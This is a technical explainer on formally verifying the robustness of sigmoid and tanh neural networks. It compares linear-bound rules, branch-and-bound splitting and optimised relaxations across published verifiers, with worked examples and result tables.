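When the result is "unknown" with linear bounds alone, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, a strategy called branch and bound. For a tanh neuron with the interval [l, u], the verifier picks a point p between l and u and creates subproblems with the intervals [l, p] and [p, u]. If it proves the property in both, the property holds for the original problem. If a subproblem remains undecided, the verifier splits it again.

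Shi and colleagues built GenBaB, a system of this kind for general activations, and added it to α,β-CROWN. GenBaB also uses a lookup table, but of splitting points instead of tangent points. Tanh has no natural splitting point like ReLU's 0, and the best choice depends on both ends of the interval.

GenBaB measures a splitting point by the sum of the relaxation areas on the two parts. The following areas for tanh on [−1, 2] show how much the choice can matter. They use CROWN's lines, with the tangent at the midpoint where a part lies on one side of 0:

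| Splitting point | Total relaxation area |
|---|---|
| No split | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, the midpoint | 0.35 |
| 0.87, close to the best | 0.25 |

Splitting at 0 leaves the interval [0, 2], where tanh bends strongly. If the split is near 0.87 instead, the curve is nearly symmetric on the left part and fairly flat on the right.

GenBaB computes splitting points before it verifies any images. It enumerates pairs of l and u between −5 and 5, tries splitting points 0.01 apart for each pair, and stores the best one. During verification, it looks up the pair closest to the actual interval. If the stored point is not inside the actual interval, GenBaB splits at the midpoint. For example, it would split [6, 8], which lies outside the table's range, at 7.

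Unlike a tangent table, GenBaB can safely round to the nearest pair. For any p between l and u, the intervals [l, p] and [p, u] cover [l, u], so splitting at p excludes no possible input to the neuron. The verifier then computes new sound lines for each part. A poor entry leaves these lines looser than necessary, so the verifier may need more splits or run out of time, but the entry cannot cause it to prove a false property.

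This table is much larger because its entries depend on both endpoints. Shi and colleagues report 4 megabytes for activations with one input, which is about the size of a 1,001-by-1,001 grid of four-byte numbers. A tangent table for right endpoints up to 5 at the same spacing would take 2 kilobytes. For operations with two inputs, such as multiplication, GenBaB uses a coarser step of 0.1, but the table still takes 800 megabytes. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid model and 55 seconds for a tanh model, and GenBaB builds it only once per model.

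### What splitting adds on sigmoid and tanh networks

Shi and colleagues first tested GenBaB on eight existing MNIST networks, using the first 100 test images for each. In the table below, 6×100 means six layers of 100 neurons, and "optimised lines" means α,β-CROWN without splitting, with lines tuned to improve the output bound. The last column is the number of images that an attack did not break, which is the most that any sound verifier could verify.

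| Network | ε | DeepPoly | CROWN | Optimised lines | GenBaB | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 43 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 38 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 38 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 39 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
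| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Splitting verified between one and nine additional images on each of six of the eight networks. On the other two, Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to help within the time available. The published result for an extension of Marabou on the 9×100 sigmoid network was 96 verified images, four more than the attack limit, and Shi and colleagues consider that result not fully valid.

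The table also compares DeepPoly with CROWN, which neither original paper does. CROWN verified more images on six networks, including all four with sigmoids, but DeepPoly verified more on two of the tanh networks. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to the bounding lines. They took the DeepPoly numbers from an earlier paper with the same settings, so differences between the implementations may also contribute.

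To measure the effect of the splitting points themselves, Shi and colleagues trained new networks on CIFAR-10. They removed the images that CROWN could already verify and those that an attack could break, which left 100 difficult images per network. The perturbation was 1/255, and each image had a time limit of 300 seconds. They then added the parts of GenBaB one at a time:

| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | Better choice of neuron | With the table |
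|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The basic version always splits at the midpoint and picks the neuron with a rule adapted from ReLU networks. GenBaB's own rule estimates more precisely how much each possible split would improve the output bound. For each candidate neuron, it carries the output's coefficients back to that neuron, then substitutes a stored linear bound on the neuron in terms of the network's input to avoid a pass through all the earlier layers.

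Most of the gain comes from a better choice of which neuron to split. Across the six networks, this raised the number of verified images from 180 to 251, and the table of splitting points added only four more. The table helped more on GeLU networks, raising the count from 74 to 82 on the 4×100 network. It probably helps less for sigmoid and tanh because the midpoint is already a good splitting point. On [−1, 2], for example, splitting at the midpoint removes 0.77 of the original area of 1.11, and moving to the best point removes only another 0.10.

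Splitting as a whole still helped at larger perturbations. On the 4×100 networks with ε = 2/255, GenBaB raised the number of verified images from 33 to 56 for sigmoid and from 15 to 26 for tanh. With ε = 8/255, the number rose from 16 to 37 for sigmoid and from 11 to 19 for tanh.

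## Fixed rules for placing a free tangent point

When the chord is not a sound upper line, CROWN uses a tangent instead, and more than one tangent point gives a sound line. If l ≥ 0, the tangent at any point of [l, u] is sound. On a crossing interval, let t be the point where the endpoint tangent through the left end touches the curve. The tangent at any d from t to u is then sound, by the mirror image of the test used in bisection.

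For lower lines, let t′ be the point where the endpoint tangent through the right end touches the curve. On a crossing interval, any tangent point from l to t′ gives a sound lower line. If u ≤ 0, any point in the interval does. For tanh on [−1, 2], the upper line can touch the curve anywhere from 0.458 to 2, and the lower line anywhere from −1 to −0.770. CROWN uses 0.458 and −0.770, the points in these ranges closest to 0.

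Several verifiers use a fixed formula to set the tangent point for each neuron. This takes almost no computation, whereas gradient-based methods adjust the points again for every verification problem.

### Why the midpoint tangent has the smallest area

Let M = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint of the interval. The average height of a straight line over an interval is its height at the midpoint, so

∫ (az + b) dz = (u − l)(aM + b), integrated from l to u.

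The area under the curve does not depend on the line, so the upper line that encloses the least area is the sound line that is lowest at M.

On a concave interval, every sound upper line has height at least φ(M) at M, and the tangent at M has exactly that height. Therefore, no other sound upper line, tangent or not, encloses less area. On a convex interval, the same argument shows that the midpoint tangent encloses the least area of any sound lower line.

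For tanh on [0, 2], the lower line is the chord, 0.482z, and the midpoint tangent is 0.420z + 0.342. At z = 1 their heights are 0.482 and 0.762, so the relaxation area is 2 × 0.280 ≈ 0.56. The tangent at u = 2, the outer endpoint that DeepPoly uses when l > 0, has height 0.893 at z = 1 and gives an area of 0.82. The tangent at 0 gives an area of 1.04.

### The best tangent on a crossing interval

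On a crossing interval the midpoint tangent may be unsound. The height at M of the tangent at d is

T(d) = φ(d) + φ′(d)(M − d), with derivative T′(d) = φ″(d)(M − d).

For positive d, φ″ is negative, so T falls until d reaches M and rises afterwards. When the chord is not sound, the best upper tangent point is therefore the larger of t and M, where T is lowest among the sound points from t to u. The best lower tangent point is the smaller of t′ and M.

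Lines that are not tangents cannot do better. If M < t, the endpoint tangent meets the curve at l and t, which lie on either side of M. Any other sound upper line is at least as high at both inputs, and therefore at M. The same argument with l and u shows that the chord encloses the least area whenever it is sound. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) also proves this two-point argument for functions of several inputs, a version needed for MaxPool, which outputs the largest of its inputs.

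With l = −1, the best upper line for tanh is the chord for u up to 0.458, the endpoint tangent for u between 0.458 and 1.917, and the midpoint tangent for larger u. The running example has u = 2, slightly above 1.917, so the midpoint tangent is best. Moving the upper tangent point from 0.458 to the midpoint, 0.5, reduces the area only from 1.113 to 1.111, which is the smallest area of any sound pair of lines on [−1, 2].

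The reduction in area grows with u. On [−1, 4] the midpoint is 1.5, where the endpoint tangent has height 1.279 and the midpoint tangent 0.905. The interval is 5 wide, so using the midpoint tangent reduces the area by about 1.87, from 5.80 to 3.93. On [−1, 6], where CROWN's lines enclose more area than two flat lines, the midpoint tangent reduces the area from 13.8 to 6.07.

### VeriNet's order of tests

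Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, built this rule into their verifier, VeriNet. They call a line optimal if it encloses the least area with the curve. VeriNet tries three upper lines in order:

1. the chord, if φ′(u) ≥ m, where m is the chord's slope;
2. the tangent at M, if its height at l is at least φ(l);
3. the endpoint tangent through the left end.

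Lower lines follow the mirrored rule. The paper gives the midpoint as (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)), which simplifies to (l + u)/2. Its proof differentiates the area with respect to the tangent point.

Only the endpoint tangent requires a numerical search, and VeriNet's search differs from both bisection and Newton's method. It starts at z = u and repeatedly moves to the positive input where the curve's slope equals the slope of the segment from the left end to the current point:

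φ′(new z) = (φ(z) − φ(l))/(z − l).

For tanh, the new point is artanh √(1 − s), where s is the slope of the segment. When z is to the right of t, s is greater than the curve's slope at z but less than its slope at t, so the new point lies between t and z. In exact arithmetic, the search can stop after any number of steps and still return a sound tangent.

The search also converges quickly because the segment's slope has its maximum at t, so a small error in the current point hardly changes the slope. For the lower line of the running example, the mirrored search starts at −1 and moves to −0.77835 and then to −0.76989, while the exact point is −0.76988. Bisection needs about 16 steps for similar accuracy.

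### DeepCert's tangent parallel to the chord

Wu and Zhang, in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*, introduced DeepCert in 2021. DeepCert also uses the chord wherever it is sound. If the chord is one of the two lines, the other is the tangent parallel to it, at the input d inside the interval where

φ′(d) = m.

If the chord is sound on neither side, DeepCert uses both endpoint tangents, as CROWN does.

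Wu and Zhang justify the rule by arguing that the lines should adapt to the curve's slopes at l and u. The rule matters most on crossing intervals where the chord is sound. For tanh on [−2, 0.3], DeepCert's parallel tangent touches at −0.818 and reduces the area from CROWN's 1.14 to 0.817. VeriNet's midpoint tangent, at −0.85, gives 0.816.

On these intervals, DeepCert's lines are the parallel pair at the chord slope. The point d has a closed formula for sigmoid and tanh, so DeepCert needs no search there either.

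### Why the smallest area can give a looser output bound

Area measures how loose a line is on average over [l, u], but the output bound depends on the line's height at the input where the bound is reached. An example is the small sigmoid network in the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues that has the dog example. Its score difference is 7σ(z₂) − σ(z₁), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the network is robust if this is positive for all x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2]. The least-area lines are 0.204z + 0.527 and 0.204z + 0.473, with an area of 0.22. The tangents at the two ends are 0.105z + 0.671 and 0.105z + 0.329, with an area of 1.37. Both pairs give their lowest bound at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where z₂ = −2 and z₁ = 0. There the least-area lower line is 0.055 below the curve, which becomes an error of 0.38 after multiplying by the weight of 7. The lower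 tangent is exact at −2, so the only error is from the upper tangent, which is 0.17 too high at 0. The tangents give a lower bound of 0.164 and prove robustness, while the least-area lines give −0.075. (The paper's own values, 0.177 and −0.079, come from rounded coefficients.) The true minimum is 0.334.

### NeWise and the exact output range

Zhang and colleagues investigated why neither VeriNet nor DeepCert was always better by recording the intervals that both computed at every layer of two networks, each with five hidden layers. On the network where VeriNet certified larger radii, its intervals were mostly narrower than DeepCert's. On the other network, DeepCert certified larger radii and VeriNet's intervals became wider from layer to layer.

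They concluded that the lines should keep each neuron's output range as narrow as possible. Their tool, NeWise, requires the upper line to pass through the curve's right end and the lower line through its left end, and then minimises the area. This leaves three cases:

- If φ′(l) < m < φ′(u), the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at l.
- If φ′(u) < m < φ′(l), the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the chord.
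- If both end slopes are less than m, the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the tangent at l.

NeWise's lines, like DeepZ's, never exceed the true output range [φ(l), φ(u)]. DeepZ gives both lines the smaller of the two end slopes, but in the last case NeWise gives each line the slope at its own end. On [−1, 2] the area between the lines is 2.97 for NeWise, compared with 4.54 for DeepZ and DeepPoly.

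Zhang and colleagues prove that NeWise's lines give the tightest possible bounds on each output if the network meets two conditions. All weights after the first layer must be non-negative, and in the first layer each input must have weights of a single sign. All neurons then reach their upper limits, u, at the same input. Every upper line is exact at u, so the upper bound on the output is exact, and the lower bound is exact for the same reason.

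In the small network above, for example, they replace the three negative weights with positive ones of the same size. The output becomes 12σ(x₁ + x₂), and NeWise's bounds, [1.430, 10.570], match its exact range. The least-area lines would give about [0.775, 11.225].

However, flat lines are also exact at these ends, so plain interval arithmetic gives the same output ranges on such networks. The theorem does not cover a direct bound on the difference between two scores, because subtracting a score introduces negative weights.

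### Ti-Lin and the unperturbed input

Xiao and colleagues considered the least-area lines too imprecise on some networks, and NeWise's lines suited mainly to networks with non-negative weights. They tried to overcome both weaknesses with a combined rule, Ti-Lin, which replaces the midpoint with v, the input that the neuron receives for the original image. Their theorem treats v ≥ 0 and v < 0 separately, but both cases reduce to the same rule. Ti-Lin uses the chord if it is sound. Otherwise, the upper tangent point is the larger of t and v, and the lower tangent point is the smaller of t′ and v.

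By the two-point argument with v in place of M, no sound upper line is lower than Ti-Lin's at v, and no sound lower line is higher. For example, suppose a neuron has the interval [−1, 4] and receives v = 0.8 for the original image. Ti-Lin's upper line touches the curve at 0.8, while VeriNet's is 0.115 above it. But the area between the upper and lower lines is larger with Ti-Lin, at 4.68 compared with 3.93 for VeriNet.

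If the allowed images form a box centred on the original image, every first-layer interval is centred on v. VeriNet and Ti-Lin then use the same lines in the first layer and can differ only in later layers.

When the chord is not sound on one side, the tangent point for that side is t = l if l ≥ 0 and t′ = u if u ≤ 0.

| Tool | Upper tangent point | Lower tangent point |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | larger of t and M | smaller of t′ and M |
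| DeepCert | where φ′(d) = m if the chord is the lower line, otherwise t | where φ′(d) = m if the chord is the upper line, otherwise t′ |
| NeWise | u | l |
| Ti-Lin | larger of t and v | smaller of t′ and v |

For tanh, the rules that depend only on the interval give these relaxation areas. The CROWN row uses the midpoint tangent on [0, 2]:

| Tool | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 4] | [−1, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
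| CROWN | 0.559 | 1.113 | 5.80 | 13.8 |
| VeriNet | 0.559 | 1.111 | 3.93 | 6.07 |
| DeepCert | 0.565 | 1.113 | 4.11 | 7.31 |
| NeWise | 0.823 | 2.97 | 4.39 | 6.16 |

For the two-neuron network introduced at the start, VeriNet and Ti-Lin give d ≤ 0.059, DeepCert gives d ≤ 0.105, the same as CROWN, and NeWise gives d ≤ 0.384. All four would report "unknown".

### Certified radii from 2020 to 2022

Henriksen and Lomuscio found that VeriNet verified considerably more images than DeepPoly on DeepPoly's sigmoid and tanh networks, which have about 3,000 hidden units. They think VeriNet's lines are the most likely reason. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lines, because the two tools also propagate bounds differently and only DeepPoly allows for rounding errors.

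Wu and Zhang came closer to isolating the effect of the bounds. They built DeepCert on CNN-Cert, a verifier for convolutional networks, and changed only the lines that bound the activations. On an eight-layer sigmoid network for MNIST, the average certified radius over 100 images rose from 0.086 with CNN-Cert to 0.103 with DeepCert. On a sigmoid version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional design, it stayed at 0.013.

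The gains over CROWN were larger. For an eight-layer tanh network, the average over ten images rose from 0.005 to 0.014. The paper's largest improvement, 286.3%, is for the same network, but with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes instead of on each change separately. Wu and Zhang say that CROWN uses two endpoint tangents on every crossing interval, whereas the 2018 paper uses the chord when it is sound. Part of the gap may therefore come from the version of CROWN they tested.

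Zhang and colleagues reimplemented DeepCert and VeriNet alongside NeWise, so that all three ran in the same framework. They took the first 100 test images of each dataset and averaged the radius over those that the network classified correctly. The table shows some of the sigmoid networks, including two from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. A network labelled 5×100 has five layers of 100 neurons:

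| Network | Weights | DeepCert | VeriNet | NeWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3×100 | mixed | 0.0086 | 0.0087 | 0.0078 |
| MNIST, 6×500 | mixed | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0685 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | mixed | 0.0539 | 0.0543 | 0.0570 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | mixed | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.1191 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 6 layers | mixed | 0.0695 | 0.0691 | 0.0735 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×100 | mixed | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |
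| MNIST, 5×100 | non-negative | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0091 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4×100 | non-negative | 0.0188 | 0.0194 | 0.0312 |

VeriNet and DeepCert were almost equal. Of the 20 networks with mixed weights, VeriNet had the larger average on 13 and DeepCert on 7, with differences below 3%.

NeWise had the largest radius on all 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, as the theorem predicts. These networks are less accurate, reaching about 90% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. On networks with both positive and negative weights, NeWise did better than both competitors on all 11 convolutional networks but 5% to 12% worse on all 9 fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks behave more like non-negative ones because their neurons share weights.

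The introduction of the NeWise paper reports improvements of up to 251.28% and 122.22%, but both figures compare the standard deviations of the radii across images, not their averages. On the eight-layer convolutional network, NeWise's average radius was about 35% larger than VeriNet's or DeepCert's.

Xiao and colleagues then tested all four rules within CNN-Cert, on ten random images per network. These are the average radii for convolutional MNIST networks with five filters per layer when every pixel may change:

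| Network | DeepCert | VeriNet | NeWise | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers | 0.03587 | 0.03594 | 0.03715 | 0.03606 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers | 0.03482 | 0.03485 | 0.03593 | 0.03502 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers | 0.03602 | 0.03024 | 0.02898 | 0.03645 |
| Sigmoid, 7 layers | 0.06192 | 0.06263 | 0.06872 | 0.06317 |
| Sigmoid, 8 layers | 0.04335 | 0.04387 | 0.04683 | 0.04433 |
| Tanh, 4 layers | 0.01015 | 0.01010 | 0.00901 | 0.01010 |
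| Tanh, 5 layers | 0.01258 | 0.01257 | 0.01115 | 0.01259 |
| Tanh, 6 layers | 0.00896 | 0.00822 | 0.00701 | 0.00901 |
| Tanh, 7 layers | 0.00899 | 0.00904 | 0.00765 | 0.00907 |
| Tanh, 8 layers | 0.00961 | 0.00965 | 0.00797 | 0.00970 |

Ti-Lin's radii in this table are at most about 1% larger than VeriNet's, except on the six-layer networks, where VeriNet's radii are much smaller than DeepCert's and Ti-Lin's for both activations. This drop appears at only one depth and may be particular to those networks or runs, so it is weak evidence against the midpoint rule.

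Xiao and colleagues report that NeWise beat Ti-Lin in only 5.71% of all cases, but those six cases were all among the nine sigmoid networks tested with a separate limit on each pixel. On tanh networks NeWise had the smallest radius every time. Its success on convolutional networks in the 2022 experiments may therefore depend on the sigmoid, since all the mixed-weight networks in that comparison used it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid networks tend towards non-negative weights because the sigmoid's outputs are never negative.

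The four rules had similar running times, between 81 and 86 seconds per image on the eight-layer MNIST networks above, so a verifier could run two of them and keep the larger radius in about twice the time.

### Later work on tangent points

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) present Ti-Lin, a verifier for networks with MaxPool, in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*. They report up to 78.6% higher certified accuracy than earlier methods, but this figure is for the MaxPool bounds, not the rule for sigmoid and tanh.

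*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) keeps CROWN's framework but automatically tunes the settings of its tangent-point search. On a convolutional tanh network for CIFAR-10, the tuned search verified one more image than plain CROWN at ε = 0.0039. On a sigmoid network for the same dataset, it placed the tangent points much closer to a single value than CROWN did. Some tangent points may therefore work well for many neurons at once, although none of the four fixed rules is designed to produce a common value.

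## Optimising the lines during verification

The fixed rules place every tangent point before the verifier computes the output bound. An optimising verifier computes the bound, then moves the lines to improve it. Each free line has one variable, either its tangent point or its slope, and the verifier restricts that variable to a range where every value gives a sound line. Gradient descent on the output bound then adjusts all the variables together. Every step produces a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound found so far.

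### One iteration on the running example

In the two-neuron network, an upper bound on d needs an upper line for the first neuron and a lower line for the second. Let t₁ and t₂ be their tangent points. On [−1, 2], t₁ can be anywhere from 0.458 to 2 and t₂ anywhere from −1 to −0.770. Bisection or a tangent table supplies the two inner limits. CROWN's lines, with t₁ = 0.458 and t₂ = −0.770, give d ≤ 0.105. An iteration from there has four steps:

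1. Backward substitution gives 0.235x₁ + 0.699x₂ − 0.829, which is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1. At that corner z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, so the bound equals the upper line's height at 2, minus the lower line's height at 1, minus 1.2.
2. The verifier differentiates the bound. The upper line's height at 2 changes at the rate φ″(t₁)(2 − t₁) ≈ −1.08, and the lower line's height at 1 changes at the rate φ″(t₂)(1 − t₂) ≈ 1.33. Moving either tangent point to the right therefore lowers the bound.
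3. With a step size of 0.1, t₁ moves to 0.566 and t₂ to −0.637.
4. The clamp returns any tangent point outside its range to the nearest limit. It leaves t₁ alone and moves t₂ back to −0.770. The tangent at −0.637 would have been 0.275 above the curve at u = 2.

The new bound is −0.012, so one step is enough to prove robustness. Further steps of the same size improve the bound and then overshoot:

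| Steps taken | t₁ | t₂ | Upper bound on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.458 | −0.770 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.566 | −0.770 | −0.012 |
| 2 | 0.674 | −0.770 | −0.127 |
| 3 | 0.776 | −0.770 | −0.216 |
| 4 | 0.718 | −0.787 | −0.148 |

After the third step, the upper line is flatter than the lower one, so the largest value moves to the corner x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1 and the gradient changes direction. Smaller steps would converge to t₁ = 0.770 and t₂ = −0.770, where both lines have slope 0.582 and d ≤ −0.220. No other pair of sound lines gives a tighter upper bound on d here. The true maximum is −0.276, and the remaining gap comes from using one straight line per neuron.

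In a deeper network, the verifier can optimise the interval of each hidden neuron in the same way. Narrower intervals change the ranges for the tangent points, so the verifier should recompute those ranges. An outdated range is still safe but gives looser bounds.

### Why one neuron can use several lines

The best line for a neuron depends on the quantity the verifier is bounding. The table compares three upper lines for tanh(z₁) on [−1, 2]. For d, the second neuron keeps its lower line of slope 0.582.

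| Upper bound on | Slope 0.071 | Slope 0.582 | Slope 0.816 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z₁) | 0.964 | 1.362 | 1.687 |
| d | 0.403 | −0.220 | 0.105 |
| tanh(z₁) − 0.816z₁ | 1.568 | 0.434 | 0.055 |

The best line for a neuron depends on which quantity the verifier is bounding. Each bound is a separate proof, which only requires its own lines to be sound. The verifier can therefore use a different line for the same neuron in every bound it computes, including the bounds on neurons in later layers.

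*Fastened CROWN* compares using one pair of lines per neuron for all bounds with choosing separate lines for each bound. With shared lines, backward substitution already gives the optimum of the corresponding linear program, so a linear-programming solver cannot improve on it, but separate lines can. However, replacing a shared line by one closer to the curve never worsens a bound, and this guarantee fails when the lines differ between bounds.

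For fixed slopes, choosing the lowest sound intercept for each upper line and the highest for each lower line never loosens any bound. The verifier therefore does not need to optimise the intercepts, so one variable per line is enough.

However, using separate lines for each bound means optimising many more variables. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 2,000 bounds, one lower and one upper per neuron, and each bound has its own variables for every earlier layer.

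### Fastened CROWN

The 2019 paper turned this idea into a method called FROWN, which optimises the tangent points within the same ranges as in the example. Wherever the chord is sound, FROWN uses it, and there is no variable to optimise. After each gradient step, it projects the tangent points back into their ranges. The optimisation problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers, so FROWN may miss the best lines, but its bounds are sound wherever it stops.

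The experiments compared certified radii with CROWN's on three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of electric-current measurements for diagnosing faults in motors. These are some of the sigmoid results when every input value may change:

| Dataset | Layers × neurons | CROWN | FROWN | Gain | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults | 4 × 20 | 0.1019 | 0.1418 | 39% | 0.74 |
| Motor faults | 12 × 20 | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 93% | 8.71 |
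| MNIST | 5 × 20 | 0.0153 | 0.0174 | 14% | 1.39 |
| MNIST | 20 × 20 | 0.0131 | 0.0166 | 27% | 44.86 |
| MNIST | 7 × 100 | 0.0140 | 0.0168 | 20% | 42.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 2,048 | 0.0069 | 0.0082 | 18% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 × 2,048 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 38% | not given |

The gains mostly grow with depth, as one would expect if looseness accumulates from layer to layer. They are smaller for ReLU networks, at 11% and 25% on the motor data at the same two depths and between 1% and 9% on CIFAR-10. FROWN can adjust only the lower line of a ReLU neuron, and only when the input interval crosses zero, whereas a sigmoid neuron always has at least one adjustable line.

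FROWN was also compared with a linear-programming method that uses up to three lines on each side of the curve. On the 12-layer motor network, this method took 153 seconds per input and reached a radius of 0.1081, well below FROWN's. For one sigmoid network, under a different measure of perturbation, its radius was 23% smaller than CROWN's, although extra lines should only help. The paper suggests that the solver sometimes failed to converge and that the random choice of test inputs also contributed, so this comparison is weak evidence of how good the extra lines could be.

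According to the main text, FROWN beat linear programming on almost all sigmoid and tanh networks. The tanh numbers are in a separate appendix. The results tables omit CROWN's running times, so they do not show how much time the optimisation adds.

### α-CROWN

α-CROWN began as a method for ReLU networks. On a crossing interval, the line αz is a sound lower bound for ReLU at every α from 0 to 1. The verifier adjusts α by gradient steps and clips it to that range. For S-shaped functions the variable is the tangent point, and Shi and colleagues credit this version to *Fastened CROWN*. The change log of Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* (2020), the library behind α,β-CROWN, lists optimised bounds for sigmoid and tanh from July 2021.

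In Shi and colleagues' MNIST tests of GenBaB, optimising the lines added far more verified images than splitting did. Across the four sigmoid networks, CROWN verified 230 images, optimising the lines added 59, and splitting added another 19. Across the four tanh networks, the corresponding figures were 141, 123 and 13. The tanh gain from optimisation is so large partly because CROWN does badly on two of those networks. Of the CIFAR-10 images that CROWN could not verify, optimising the lines alone verified 126 of 400 on sigmoid networks and 31 of 200 on tanh networks.

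### α-sig and its map from slope to intercept

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, optimise the slope instead of the tangent point. Their method, α-sig, needs a formula for the intercept of the tangent with a given slope m. At the tangent point x, the slopes of the line and the sigmoid agree:

m = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))².

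Multiplying by the denominator and dividing by e^(−x) gives

m(e^x + 2 + e^(−x)) = 1.

Since e^x + e^(−x) = 2cosh(x), this is the same as 2m(cosh(x) + 1) = 1, and therefore

x = ±A, where A = arcosh(1/(2m) − 1).

An upper line touches the curve where it is concave, at x = A, and a lower line touches it where it is convex, at x = −A. The intercept is σ(x) − mx, so

upper intercept = 1/(1 + e^(−A)) − mA,

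lower intercept = 1/(1 + e^A) + mA.

For the running example rescaled to the sigmoid on [−2, 4], the slope 0.1454 gives A ≈ 1.540 and intercepts of 0.600 and 0.400. CROWN's lower line also has intercept 0.400. The tangent points are the equal-slope points from exact shifting, written with a different inverse function.

The derivative of the intercept with respect to the slope is −x, so a small increase δ in the slope changes the intercept by about −xδ. The line therefore pivots around its tangent point.

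Each slope also needs limits, which are the curve's slopes at the two ends of the tangent point's range. To find the steepest slope, α-sig approximates the sigmoid near the current guess with a quadratic, solves exactly for the quadratic's tangent through the endpoint, and repeats. If the result falls on the wrong side of the exact solution, as it can with Newton's method, the limit is slightly too steep. The intercept formula would not correct this error because it does not compare the line with the curve at the endpoint.

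The paper's test for whether the chord is sound contains a misprint. It compares the inputs l and u where it should compare σ(l) and σ(u), and as printed it never selects the chord. Once corrected, the test is equivalent to CROWN's slope test.

When the chord is sound, the line must take both its slope and its intercept from the chord. The formula above gives the parallel tangent, which is also sound but higher. For tanh on [−2, 0.3], the tangent's intercept is 0.228 and the chord's is 0.128.

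In each iteration, α-sig goes backwards through the network and checks the sign of each neuron's coefficient, which determines whether the neuron needs an upper or a lower line. It then computes the gradient, updates the slopes and clips them to their limits. It takes the intervals [l, u] from plain interval arithmetic at the start and never tightens them.

Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN, at 300 iterations each, on randomly generated sigmoid networks with four hidden layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons. They bounded the sum of the outputs from below, with every input between −1 and 1. When all networks had the same distribution of weights, α-sig's bound was better on all 20 networks with at least 50 neurons per layer, but only by 0.1% to 1.3%. On the ten smaller networks, it ranged from 33% worse to 28% better. In a second experiment with progressively smaller weights, α-CROWN's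 bound was better on most of the small networks, by up to 32%. They attribute these weaker results for α-sig to its loose starting intervals.

| Neurons per layer | α-CROWN | α-sig |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.4 s | 0.10 s |
| 100 | 37.9 s | 0.40 s |
| 500 | 53.4 s | 2.65 s |
| 1,000 | 82.9 s | 9.98 s |

α-CROWN takes almost the same time for 5 neurons as for 100, so the speed-up of 360 on the smallest networks probably reflects fixed overhead in the software. The factor of 8 at 1,000 neurons is more informative, and part of it comes from keeping the starting intervals.

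FROWN had already searched the same set of tangents in 2019, with the tangent point as the variable, although Chevalier and colleagues state that no earlier method could optimise a maximally tight sigmoid relaxation. The small differences on larger networks are consistent with this overlap. Chevalier and colleagues add the explicit formula and a fast implementation. Their experiments did not include trained networks or tanh.

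### A search with two shared settings

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* optimises only a starting point and a multiplier, which all neurons share. For an upper line, the method places the tangent point at the starting point (between 0.01 and 2), then repeatedly multiplies it by the multiplier (between 1.01 and 3) until the line is sound. Unlike CROWN, it does not then move the point back towards 0. Lower lines use negative starting points. The paper also lists negative multipliers for them, which must be a misprint, since they would move the point to the wrong side of 0.

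SMAC, an automatic configuration tool, chooses the settings. It tries 150 combinations for each image, fitting a statistical model to the resulting output bounds to pick the next one. The search needs no gradients, but it gives much less control than optimising one variable per neuron. For example, with a starting point of 1, a neuron with the interval [3, 5] gets the tangent at 1, which is sound but higher than the tangent at 3 over the whole interval.

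The experiments used the first 100 test images for each network and perturbation size. The baseline was CROWN with α-optimisation for sigmoid and plain CROWN for tanh. The paper explains this difference by saying that α-optimisation is unavailable for tanh, but the auto_LiRPA change log contradicts this.

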